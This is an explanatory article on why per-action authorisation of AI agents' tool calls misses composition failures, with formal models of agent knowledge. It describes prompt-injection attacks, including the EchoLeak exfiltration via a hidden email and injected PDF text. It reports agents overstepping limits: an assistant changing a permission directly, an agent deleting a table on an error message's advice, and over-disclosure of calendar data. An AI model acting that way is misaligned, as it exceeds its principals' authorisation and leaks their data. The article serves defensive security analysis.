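# Limits of per-action authorisation for AI agents, and policies on what an agent may know

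## How an agent's tool calls are authorised one at a time

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools and reading what they return. The tools may search a database, open a file, send an email or move money, so an organisation that deploys an agent needs a way to decide what the agent may do with them. A common method is a per-action check, in which a separate program compares each tool call, by itself, with written rules and allows or refuses it before it runs. This check can stop an action that is wrong in itself, but information is harder to protect this way because an agent may combine or pass on the results of several permitted calls and so disclose something its operator meant to keep back. A policy could instead govern what the agent, or the reader of its output, may learn.

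### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, makes it an agent by giving it the user's task and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The orchestrator runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before each reply. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The sequence of calls, results and outputs for one task is called a run.

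Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The model proposes a database query, receives the sales figures in its context, and then proposes an email containing the summary. Both tools run with credentials the user has delegated. Errico separates a call's output, which is what the tool returns, from its effect, which is what changes in the outside world. Nobody can undo the email's effect. The query changes nothing, but its output stays in the context and can shape every later call.

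### One call through a check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind within AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the general release to 3 March. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* concerns a tool that issues refunds, which only a user named John may operate, and only for small amounts. AWS writes the rule in Cedar, its open-source language for authorisation policies. In plain pseudocode it comes to this:

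```
permit  process_refund
when    caller is "John"
and     amount < 500
```

Suppose John asks the agent to refund a customer $120, and the model proposes a call to the refund tool. A gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and turns it into an authorisation request. In Cedar's documentation, such a request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context. The principal is the person asking, in this case John, whose name comes from the token he received when he signed in. The action is the refund. In AWS's scheme, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the call's argument, an amount of 120.

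The policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, now looks for matches. If any "forbid" rule matches, it refuses the call. If no "forbid" rule matches and at least one "permit" rule does, it allows the call. If no rule matches, it refuses the call, an arrangement that security engineers call default deny. John's $120 refund matches the permit rule, so the gateway forwards the call and the result returns to the model. If the model had proposed $900, no rule would have matched and the refund tool would never have received the call. AWS states the requirement in this example as $500 or less, but the rule it prints tests for less than $500. The engine applies the rule as written, so it would also refuse a refund of exactly $500.

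A plain Cedar rule in AgentCore can use only a few inputs. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the caller, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds the current time. These inputs are not equally trustworthy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that the model cannot alter the information about the caller in a signed token, but it writes the arguments. This hardly matters for an amount of money, since the tool will pay out the same number that the policy engine tested. It matters more when an argument is a factual claim, such as the reason for a refund.

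The last step is to log the decision. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) traces a single email call whose log entry holds a fingerprint of the call, the policy version in force, a fingerprint of the system's state, the decision and the time. Each entry also links to the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. An investigator can use the log to replay a decision. In Fatmi's trace, the engine had deferred the email for human approval. When the call is replayed, the engine defers it again under the same policy and state, and refuses it under a stricter policy.

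### A proposed standard and its test

AWS's gateway is one product. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes an open specification for the same job, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits, for example a maximum of $5,000 per transaction. A hook in the agent framework (code that runs before every tool call) hands the proposed call to the engine, which works through a fixed series of tests:

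1. Is the passport active, and does it list this capability?
2. Does a policy pack, meaning a versioned set of rules for one kind of action, cover the call?
3. Has the agent's identity been through as strict a verification as the pack demands?
4. Does the call break any rule in the pack?

If any check fails, the call is refused with a reason code that the framework can turn into an explanation for the user. A call that passes goes ahead, or goes to a human if the passport requires approval. Uchibeke had specified the approval step but not yet built it into the reference software. The sample pack for refunds shows the weakness of arguments that make claims. It requires the model to supply a reason code for the refund from an approved list, but doesn't check that the reason is true, so a misled model can supply a false one and still satisfy the rule.

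Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost anything, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model declined to make the call in 202 attempts, so its training filtered out about a quarter. At the hardest level none of 879 attempts succeeded, but the agent there had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so no transfer, legitimate or not, could have gone through. The results support the claim that persuading the model did not get anyone around the hook. They give little evidence on how well a policy that a bank could actually use would separate good transfers from bad ones. Participants also chose their own level, and the paper's author founded the company that develops the software being evaluated.

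### What the checks are meant to contain

The contestants typed their persuasive messages directly to the agent. An attacker can also hide such messages in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a PDF can contain invisible text instructing the agent to send its summary, including personal data, to an outside address. This works because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data within a single context window, as AWS acknowledges in its security guidance.

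An agent that follows such an instruction is a confused deputy, a term dating from 1988 for a privileged program tricked into misusing its authority. In Errico's example, an agent with write access to a database reads an error message that recommends deleting a table of user sessions, then deletes the table using valid credentials.

Least privilege limits damage in advance by giving each component only the permissions its job requires. A scheduling assistant, for example, can open calendars but has no administrator rights over the company's email and files. Delegated identity similarly has the agent act with the permissions of the person making the request instead of broad permissions of its own, so an agent working for a Sales employee can open Sales records but not Finance invoices.

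AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through the Sales and Finance case. The employee's sign-in token carries a signed tag naming their department. The agent exchanges the token for temporary credentials that open only that department's partition of the database. Since the agent's own role has no access to the database, even a hijacked agent's request for invoices is refused. The protection is weaker for document search, where the agent's code applies the department filter. AWS suggests separate document stores for customers who need stricter isolation.

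Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what an agent may do for that user. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala describes a test assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had attacked it. Vuppala recommends delegating a single task, such as submitting one request for viewing access, instead of a role, and having the application recognise the agent as the caller and refuse anything beyond that task.

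### The case for checking outside the model

Defenders of per-action authorisation argue that a control naturally belongs between the model and the orchestrator, because the model can affect the world only through the orchestrator. AWS advises treating the model as untrusted at that point. Rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, are less secure because an attacker's text enters the same context and may override them. That text cannot reach a rule in a gateway. AWS finds fixed workflows inadequate as the main control because they remove much of the reason for using a language model along with much of the uncertainty. It finds human approval of every step inadequate too, because people grow tired and stop looking closely.

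Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same position in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. "The model is never the control," they write, and they call default deny at the point of tool invocation the most critical pattern in agent security. They also advise against letting any one agent combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post about the same guidance, calls for authorising every request independently. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a product that does this, but the argument does not depend on the product.

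Rule-based authorisation is appealing in large part because it is deterministic: the same request under the same rules always gets the same decision, however persuasive the conversation that led to it. Some developers use a second language model to screen the first one's calls, but Uchibeke objects that an attacker can manipulate the screening model too.

People and software can also audit the rules. Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, it is possible to prove properties of a whole set of policies. In an AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition goods, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The edit loosens the rule, although it looks like a further restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, now passes. AWS's analysis tool compares the two versions and flags the new one as more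 permissive.

Uchibeke describes an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction that proposes a charge of $500. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts files and network connections, lets the charge through because the network call is ordinary, but the per-action check refuses it. Errico's specification includes a rule against any command that deletes an entire database, whoever asks and for whatever reason, and delegated credentials block the forbidden read of Finance invoices. These are real gains, and in each case the violation is visible in the call itself, in the amount, the command or the record it names.

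Per-action authorisation works only on calls that pass through the check. Errico notes that a gateway misses direct web requests, shell commands and raw database connections, and Uchibeke's hook runs only if the agent framework invokes it. Uchibeke and Fatmi also limit their checks to the action itself. Uchibeke excludes unintended side effects of permitted actions and attacks that work through content. Fatmi excludes intent and meaning, arguing that judging them would destroy the determinism that makes the check worth having.

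### The current call or the whole session

Errico does not accept that boundary. AARM is a specification for systems that keep a record of the session (the user's original request, the earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data the agent has read) and evaluate each new call together with that record. One of its sample rules amounts to the following:

```
deny  send_email
when  recipient is outside the company
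and   session has already read personal data
```

The call includes the recipient but not what the agent read earlier, so an engine that received only the call could not apply the last line. Under AARM, history can also count in the agent's favour. If the user began by asking the agent to clean up test data, the system may allow a deletion that policy would normally refuse, or ask a human to confirm it. When the record doesn't contain enough information to decide, as with a change of credentials outside the usual maintenance window, the system suspends the call until it has more.

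Some products marketed as runtime authorisation already take history into account. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can, for example, permit a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. AWS writes these rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported Dogwood's open-source release. One AgentCore gateway can therefore enforce both rules that use history and rules that don't, so the product's name doesn't show which kind a given customer relies on. "Per-action check" here means a check based on the current call alone. The first version of the Open Agent Passport is a per-action check. Uchibeke writes that it "evaluates each tool call independently", and concedes that a series of small transfers, each within its limit, could add up to a sum the policy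 was meant to prevent.

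## How a breach can pass every check

In a composition failure, each call passes its own check, but the calls together violate the overall policy. The series of small transfers that Uchibeke's check would miss is an example.

### What counts as a composition failure

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the idea an exact form. They treat a run as a sequence of actions. A local rule decides whether each action is permitted at the moment the agent takes it, and a global policy, written Φ, expresses what the user authorised for the run as a whole. In the simplest case, a failure is a run a1, a2, ... an for which

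```
auth(a1), auth(a2), ..., auth(an)  are all true
but the run as a whole violates Φ
```

Their Φ has five parts. The agent must stay within the user's task (intent). What it discloses may depend only on information that the declared purpose entitles it to use (purpose). Its outputs must not draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in ways the policy rules out (provenance). Its disclosures must stay within what the user agreed to, individually and in total (consent). It must get any delegated authority confirmed again before using it (delegation). A breach of the purpose requirement may show up only when someone compares two runs, but a single run is enough to break any of the other four.

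Whether a run is a composition failure depends on the policy and the check. If a company has never decided who may know its salaries, it has no policy on salaries for a sequence of calls to violate. The same run can also be a composition failure under one check and an ordinary refusal under another. For example, Errico's sample rule, which blocks outside email once the session has read personal data, would refuse the second call in a run that a plain per-action check lets through.

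The definition doesn't require an attacker or a misbehaving model. Pandey and colleagues focus mainly on an agent that has a legitimate purpose and looks harmless at every step. They don't claim that the underlying fact is new, since computer scientists showed in the 1980s that secure components can form an insecure system. The definition excludes breaches where the access itself was unauthorised, as when an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal in June 2026, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

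### Three patterns

The simplest pattern is a permitted read followed by a permitted send. Suppose a company lets its support agent open customer records and email the couriers it works with. The agent opens a record to find a delivery address, then includes the customer's payment history in its email to the courier. Both actions were allowed, but the courier should not have received the payment history, and a check on the email's recipient would not reveal where the text came from. An agent can also leak data by writing to a public code repository, according to Microsoft's (2025) account of how it defends its products against prompt injection. Microsoft adds that an agent can leak a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if an outsider can observe the effect.

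In the second pattern, small disclosures add up to a breach. A user tells her assistant that it may offer a recruiter a few of her free hours. The assistant offers an hour on Monday. The recruiter declines, so the assistant offers two on Tuesday, and it continues until the recruiter knows roughly when she is free all week. Each message contains the kind of information she agreed to share, but the total exceeds what she agreed to, and a reviewer would notice this only by keeping track across messages.

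The third pattern is inference. Suppose a finance agent may report a team's total monthly pay, but nobody outside human resources may learn what an individual earns. In September the team's total is $41,000. In October, after one person has left and nobody else's pay has changed, it is $34,500. The staff directory, which everyone may read, shows who left, so anyone with both reports can work out that she earned $6,500 a month. Her salary is a protected conclusion, meaning a fact that a given party must not learn. Neither report states it, so a filter that searched each report for individual salaries would find nothing.

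Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this aggregation inference. In Tallam's example, two agents each retrieve a different dataset, and a third combines them into an answer for the user. An organisation can establish that the first two agents were allowed to read their datasets and still not know whether the combination reveals something that neither dataset did alone. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that this problem would remain even if developers completely solved prompt injection, because it arises in normal operation. The paper also cites work in which agents with web search identified anonymous interviewees through a series of individually harmless steps.

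These patterns need different remedies because each lacks a different piece of information. Stopping the email to the courier would require a record of where the text came from. Protecting the user's calendar would require a running count, and protecting the salary would require some estimate of what the reader already knows.

### EchoLeak and the claim that every step was authorised

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of a read followed by a send. Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to the model's context. The security company Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft completed its fix in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack,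 according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim's account of the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step brought the email into the context along with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them to an outside server when it displayed the answer. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

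Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, draws a lesson common in discussions of agent security: "Every individual action was authorized. The combination was catastrophic." It reasons that Copilot had permission to read the company's files in OneDrive and SharePoint and to send to Microsoft's own domains.

According to Microsoft's documentation of Copilot's architecture, Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open. The employee was allowed to read the internal files, and the attacker's email was in the employee's own mailbox, so Copilot broke no access rule by retrieving them together.

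The claim about sending is weaker, because several safeguards stood between the confidential data and the outside world. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe them in *EchoLeak*. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed this email. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise the form this one took. A browser policy limited the sites from which the page could load content, and the request did comply with it, because it went to an approved Microsoft service, which then passed it on to the attacker.

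Only the browser policy fits Okta's description, since the browser applied its list of approved sites as written and the attack still defeated the list's purpose. The classifier gave a wrong result, and the link filter had a gap. In its entry in the public register of software flaws, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft classes the flaw as a form of injection rather than a fault in permissions. In this form of injection, a program fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component will use.

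Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own, which further undermines the idea that it had permission to send. The data left through Copilot's answer, and the employee's software made the outside request. A gateway that checked every tool call would have approved the reads and had no send to refuse. Okta's sentence would be more accurate if it said that the access permissions allowed every read, that no access rule covered the combination, and that the filters meant to compensate for this failed. EchoLeak is a composition failure with respect to the access permissions, but it is also an ordinary failure of content filtering.

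Better filters would presumably have stopped this email, but Microsoft does not think filters alone are enough. It describes its classifier as probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. Microsoft therefore says it designs its systems so that a successful injection should still do no harm. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce.

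Ravia identifies the main fault as what Aim calls an "LLM scope violation", where instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure, describes the conditions more simply as access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to get data out. He had already seen related attacks on a dozen other products. On either account, the problem was that an outsider's email could direct what happened to internal files once both were in the same context, and permissions to open the email or the files did not address this.

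Most of the evidence about the mechanism comes from Aim, which sells a product meant to stop such attacks. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft accepted the flaw as real and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The United States' National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5, partly because only Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the component at fault.

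### A calendar disclosed a little at a time

Pandey and colleagues tested the second pattern, accumulating disclosure, on a live agent. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, a calendar task in which the user's consent limited how much the agent could disclose in total. They ran the task 60 times with no guard, 60 times with a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose, and 60 times with a guard that tracked what the agent had disclosed so far and refused any action once the total exceeded the limit. They then repeated the experiment with Gemma-4.

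| Guard | Qwen3-30B: runs that over-disclosed | Gemma-4: runs that over-disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Cumulative disclosure | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without a guard, Qwen3-30B disclosed more than the user had agreed to in 37% of runs (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). Every call in those runs was locally permitted. The model never over-disclosed in two sets of 60 control runs, one on a benign task and one described as having "clean intent", so the failure depended on how the task was set up.

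The guard on declared purpose made no measurable difference. Two fewer runs out of 60 is well within chance (p = 0.85). This is expected, because a message offering another slot does serve the purpose of arranging a meeting. A guard that examines such messages one at a time has no grounds for refusing any of them, and making it stricter about purpose would not help.

The cumulative guard scored zero failures, as any guard that works as designed must, because the experiment counts a failure when the total exceeds the bound and the guard exists to refuse actions that would exceed it. Pandey and colleagues accept this, and read the result as confirmation that their implementation does what they intended. The number of false blocks is more useful, because a guard could also score zero failures by refusing everything. This guard blocked none of the 60 benign runs and none of the 60 clean-intent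 runs, though with samples of that size the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 5% in each group.

The guard also had an easier task than it would in an office, because the experimenters supplied the bound. A user who says "offer them a few times" has not given a number, so somebody has to choose one for her. Somebody also has to decide what the count covers. If the count restarts with every run, an assistant that contacts the same recruiter in five runs could stay within the bound each time and still reveal her schedule for the week.

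Gemma-4 never over-disclosed, with or without a guard. Pandey and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the user authorised the agent to share only a narrow window of time. Claude kept to the window in all ten runs, and when the request was deliberately vague, it asked for clarification instead of calling a tool. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even so, the models clearly differ in whether they over-disclose, although a per-action check leaves the same gap for all of them. An organisation that relies on a well-behaved model could therefore change its exposure by replacing that model, even if its rules stay the same.

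The experiment used one synthetic task and two models, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often agents over-disclose in real use. They do show that an agent can exceed a user's consent using only permitted calls, and that checking each call against the declared purpose may do nothing to prevent it.

### Are these just badly written permissions?

A sceptic might reply that composition failures don't need a new name, because giving the support agent access to payment histories was an ordinary mistake. Access rules are often too broad, and tightening them would prevent many of these failures.

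EchoLeak is partly such a case. Reddy and Gujral argue that if an assistant never uses emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, the attack "fails by design". Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Both can be true, because Microsoft would have had to build Reddy and Gujral's rule into the product. Errico's sales assistant is easier to fix. If it can email only the leadership team, it cannot email the sales figures to an outsider, whatever it has read. Microsoft does something similar in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but the user has to approve and send it. Limiting email may not be enough, though, because Copilot had no email tool during EchoLeak either and the data still leaked.

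A check with a fixed list of permitted calls and no memory of earlier ones allows every sequence that an agent can build from that list. Suppose one job requires call A, another requires call B, and the policy forbids A followed by B. An agent with both permissions can make A and then B in one run. Narrowing the list by removing either permission prevents this but makes one of the jobs impossible, so no fixed list can enforce the policy while allowing both jobs.

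The sceptic can reasonably reply that permissions should be issued separately for each task, so that a run doing the first job gets only A. Okta recommends a version of this, in which access changes with the agent's job, and Vuppala similarly advises delegating a single task instead of a role. Together, removing permissions that no job needs and separating those that belong to different jobs should prevent a large share of composition failures, with less effort than most of the alternatives.

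The difficult cases are jobs that need all the permissions at once. A purchasing assistant might have to check whether a supplier's proposed delivery date fits the production plan, then reply to the supplier. It can't do this without permission to read an outsider's email, open an internal document and write to someone outside the company. The company is willing to let the supplier learn whether the date is suitable, but not what else is in the plan. No choice of which tools to allow can express that distinction, because it depends on what the reply contains and where that content came from. Reddy and Gujral's separation of outside from internal sources does not apply here, because it makes an exception when the user explicitly asks to include outside material, as this user has. They also accept that separating the sources can make the assistant overlook relevant information. Okta goes further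 and says that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless". That overstates a real loss, since an agent that can only search one database is still of some use.

Calendar sharing only sometimes needs a limit on the total disclosed. If the user already knows that she wants to meet on Tuesday afternoon, she can give permission to share that afternoon, and no one has to count the slots shared. If the two sides have to search the week for a suitable hour, any slot might be the one they need, so each slot has to be permitted individually and the limit has to apply to the total number shared.

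One could also write that limit as a permission to share a slot if the agent has shared fewer than five already. If "permission" includes rules of this kind, the sceptic is right that the calendar failures came from badly written permissions. But such a rule depends on what the agent has already disclosed, so it is more than a per-action check. The disagreement is then mostly about what "permission" means.

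The payroll reports are harder to repair in this way. The finance department may have good reason to publish a total in both September and October. Refusing to report on small teams would not solve the problem, because the subtraction works as well for sixty people as for six, as long as only one person has left and nobody else's pay has changed. The October report reveals the missing salary only to a reader who also saw September's, so whether the agent should be allowed to send it depends on what that reader already knows.

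## What it means for an agent to know something

Any rule that depends on what a reader already knows has to define knowing, and the word is ambiguous when one of the parties is a language model.

Suppose a company has 16 employees, four in each of four departments, and its owners have decided to dismiss one of them. For now, only the owners and their outside accountant may know who it is. The staff use an agent that answers questions about rooms, schedules and building access. The agent can open a calendar entry for the exit meeting, which shows the employee's department but not their name. It can also open a list of the four people whose badges expire this month, one from each department, including the employee who is leaving.

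### Five senses of "know"

If one of the owners asks whether the agent knows the name, she could mean any of five things.

| Sense | In this case | What software can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read | The agent's credentials open both sources | All of it, from the access rules |
| Data in context | The agent has opened both, and the model can read the text | All of it, because the orchestrator assembles the context |
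| Able to derive | The name follows from the two sources | Nothing directly; someone has to work out what follows |
| Has derived | The model has put the two together | Only what the model writes down |
| Has disclosed | The agent has told someone | The words it sent, but not what the recipient concludes |

An agent looking for a free room may read both sources without connecting them, and so never derive the name. It can still disclose the name by forwarding both documents to a colleague who makes the connection herself.

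On the standard definition in logic, a party knows every logical consequence of what it knows, whether or not it has derived it. Halpern and O'Neill discuss this old problem, called logical omniscience, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*. By that standard, someone holding an encrypted message may "know" its contents even if no real computer could decrypt it. They suggest that security policies could instead count only what a party with limited computing power can work out. That helps with encryption, where people have a fair idea of which computations are infeasible. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what a language model can infer, and the answer changes whenever the operator installs a better model. If a policy protects a conclusion, it is therefore safer to treat the agent as knowing whatever it could derive, although this counts as known many things that nobody has noticed.

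Someone still has to decide which conclusions follow from which information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), a benchmark for agents with several tools, uses cases in which the combined tool results support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. Ordinary text rarely allows a proof, so the cases are judged and audited to determine whether the results support the conclusion.

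Measuring disclosure takes more than logging an agent's messages. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) shows that even a monitor with the exact frequency of every message cannot determine how much private information the messages carry, unless it also has data on which private facts went with which message. For example, an agent might suggest Tuesday half the time and Wednesday the other half. It may be choosing at random or according to a secret that is true half the time, and the frequencies would be the same.

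### Knowledge as the possibilities that remain

On the usual formal definition, a party knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible world consistent with what that party has observed. Halpern and O'Neill state this for a system with several participants, human or software. Each participant has a local state, which contains everything it has access to: what it started with, the messages it has sent and received, perhaps the reading of a clock. A "point" is one moment in one possible history of the whole system. In slightly simplified notation, for a participant i:

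```
possible(i, now) = every point at which i's local state
                   is the same as it is now

i knows F   if   F is true at every point in possible(i, now)
```

Secrecy is then the absence of such knowledge. In its strictest form, one participant can never rule out any state that another might be in. Halpern and O'Neill consider this too strong for almost any real system, since a participant who knows the time can rule out states that occur only at other times. They let the designer choose which part of the state to protect and which possibilities others may rule out. The company's owners could protect the name and let everyone learn when the meeting is.

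*Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) applies the same idea to a program with secret inputs and public outputs. In one of its examples, a program adds two secret numbers and publishes the result, 10. The observer's knowledge is the set of pairs that add up to 10, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. A smaller set means more knowledge, and each new output either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The payroll reports work the same way. Many salaries are possible for the employee who left when only the September report is out, but the October report narrows them to one.

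Askarov and Sabelfeld's rule, gradual release, lets the set shrink only when the program deliberately releases information, which is called declassification. Every other output must leave the set unchanged. Publishing a released number again is harmless because it rules out no further possibilities. But a program breaks the rule if it releases one secret only when another secret is true, since an observer who sees no release learns that the second secret is false.

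The rule mainly governs where information is released and does not limit how much. If the owners declared both the calendar entry and the badge list releasable, gradual release would allow both, and the name could be inferred from them. Askarov and Sabelfeld sketch an extension that also specifies what each release may reveal. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) describes what is revealed as knowledge gain, the possibilities that an observation newly rules out, and treats a policy as an upper bound on that gain.

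### Knowledge as a probability

A definition that looks only at what is possible misses some serious leaks. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, Bob types a word chosen at random from a list of n words, and the system shows it on Alice's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray hits the system and Alice sees a random word from the list instead. She can never rule out any word, so on the possible-worlds definition Bob's word stays secret. Yet once she sees a word, the probability that Bob typed it is

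```
1 - ε(n - 1)/n
```

With 1,000 words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, her probability for the right word goes from 0.1% to about 99%.

Her new figure is a posterior probability, which takes her observations into account. She can calculate it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the earlier probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing this observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

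Suppose a recipient has no reason to suspect that any particular employee is being dismissed, and so gives each of the sixteen a probability of 1/16. The calendar entry would not name this department if the person worked in another one, so it rules out twelve employees and leaves four, each with a probability of 1/4. The badge list also rules out twelve employees but leaves one in each department, assuming that the other three badges expire by coincidence, whoever is leaving. Exactly one employee is in both groups of four.

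| What the recipient has seen | Employees still possible | Probability for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 16 | 1/16 |
| Calendar entry | 4, all in one department | 1/4 |
| Badge list | 4, one in each department | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The owners could now set a rule that nobody outside the permitted group may reach a probability above 1/3 for any employee. Either source alone is acceptable because it gives a probability of 1/4, but reading both, in either order, is not, because together they give a probability of 1. Any ceiling from 1/4 up to just under 1 produces the same results. A fixed list of permissions cannot produce these results because it does not take earlier calls into account.

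The source that completes the identification may look no more revealing than the one read before it. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, measures a leak by how many bits closer it brings the observer's belief to the truth. Picking one employee out of 16 takes four bits, and each source supplies two. Counting excluded employees instead would make the second source look milder, because it removes three people where the first removed twelve. The paper proves that the flows in a series add up to the total, provided each resulting belief is the starting point for the next. A limit of two bits per call would therefore miss the dismissal, which a limit on the total would catch.

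The calculation depends on the starting probabilities. A recipient who has heard that the finance department is losing a post already starts from a probability of 1/4, and would learn the name from the badge list alone. The example also provides a list of 16 candidates, which real tasks seldom do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts and infers a relationship that none of them disclosed. Nobody has a list of every relationship a person might have, or a probability for each.

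### Whose knowledge counts

Both definitions describe what a particular party knows, so a policy has to specify the party. This could be the agent, the user who gave it the task, or the recipient of its output, who may or may not be the user.

A limit on the agent is the easiest to enforce, since the orchestrator controls the context. The agent would be allowed to open either the calendar entry or the badge list in a given run, but not both, so an attacker who hijacked that run could not extract the combination. But the limit would also stop an agent that needed both sources for a harmless job, such as booking the meeting room and reminding people to renew their badges. An employee could still get around it by asking about the calendar in one run and the badges in another, then combining the answers himself.

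A limit on the recipient is closer to what the owners care about. If the agent reads both sources and replies only that the small meeting room is free at three, the recipient is still at 1/16. But it is hard to establish who the recipients are and what they already have. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) distinguishes an observer who sees only the final answer from one who also sees the agent's queries, tool arguments, notes to memory or messages to other agents. If the agent searches an outside legal database for notice periods and includes the employee's name in the query, the database's operator has the name, even if the final answer omits it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a policy limiting disclosure to an approved recipient must also bind any agent that takes over part of the task, and the tools through which it releases information.

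The user's knowledge matters mainly because it can make a refusal pointless. An owner who already knows the name learns nothing about it from the two sources. But her permission to know it doesn't extend to the people she asks the agent to write to, so giving the agent her access rights, as delegated identity does, doesn't solve the problem.

For most secrets of this kind, then, the policy should govern who may receive the information. When nobody can tell who will see the output, limiting what enters the agent's context is a cautious substitute, because an agent can't pass on the contents of a document it never opened.

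### Training, memory, shared halves and false conclusions

That last inference fails if the model learned the same fact in training. Halpern and O'Neill's definition allows for this, since a local state can include information a participant had at the start. If the training data contained a news item about cuts in the finance department, the model starts with four candidates instead of 16. In practice, no log lists what a model learned in training, so a record of its tool results shows only part of what it could derive.

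Memory between sessions raises a different problem. Suppose the agent reads the calendar entry on Monday and saves a note, then reads the badge list in a new session on Thursday. If the ceiling is applied to each run separately, the calculated probability is 1/4 both times, even though the note and the badge list together give the agent everything it needs. Lahjouji and Colaco add that information an agent saves while working for one user may later reach another.

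Halpern and O'Neill recommend assuming perfect recall, in which a participant's current state preserves all its earlier ones, rather than trusting anyone to forget. For a human recipient this seems right, because nobody can erase what she remembers or the emails she has kept. For an agent whose context the operator has deleted, the assumption can be too strict about which pieces of information the agent may combine, because it counts the deleted ones as still known. It can also be too lenient about repeated information. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) explains that a definition based on perfect recall lets a system send "old news" even if the policy no longer permits that information to flow. For example, if an agent loses its right to read a calendar on Tuesday, forgets an entry, and receives that entry again on Thursday, it regains information it no longer had, but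 the definition doesn't count this as learning anything. Askarov and Chong responded to this problem by defining knowledge for observers who forget.

Suppose one agent has read the calendar entry and another has read the badge list. Each is at 1/4, and neither knows the name. Halpern and O'Neill's framework can define an additional participant whose local state consists of both agents' states, and that participant does know the name. The owners should worry about this imaginary participant only if the agents can exchange messages or report to the same person. In that case, the policy has to treat them as one party or examine what passes between them. Treating all of a company's agents as one party would be safe but hardly workable, because together they have probably read enough to exceed most ceilings. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that if the agents belong to different organisations, each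 organisation sees only its own side of the exchange.

A conclusion can also be probable and false. Clarkson and colleagues describe an attacker who is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C 1% each. The password is C. He tries A, fails, and now considers B and C equally likely. His uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so by a measure based on uncertainty, nothing leaked. But he has dropped a false belief, and by their measure he has gained 5.64 bits. Conversely, a faulty program can make an observer more confident of something untrue, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation and count as a negative flow.

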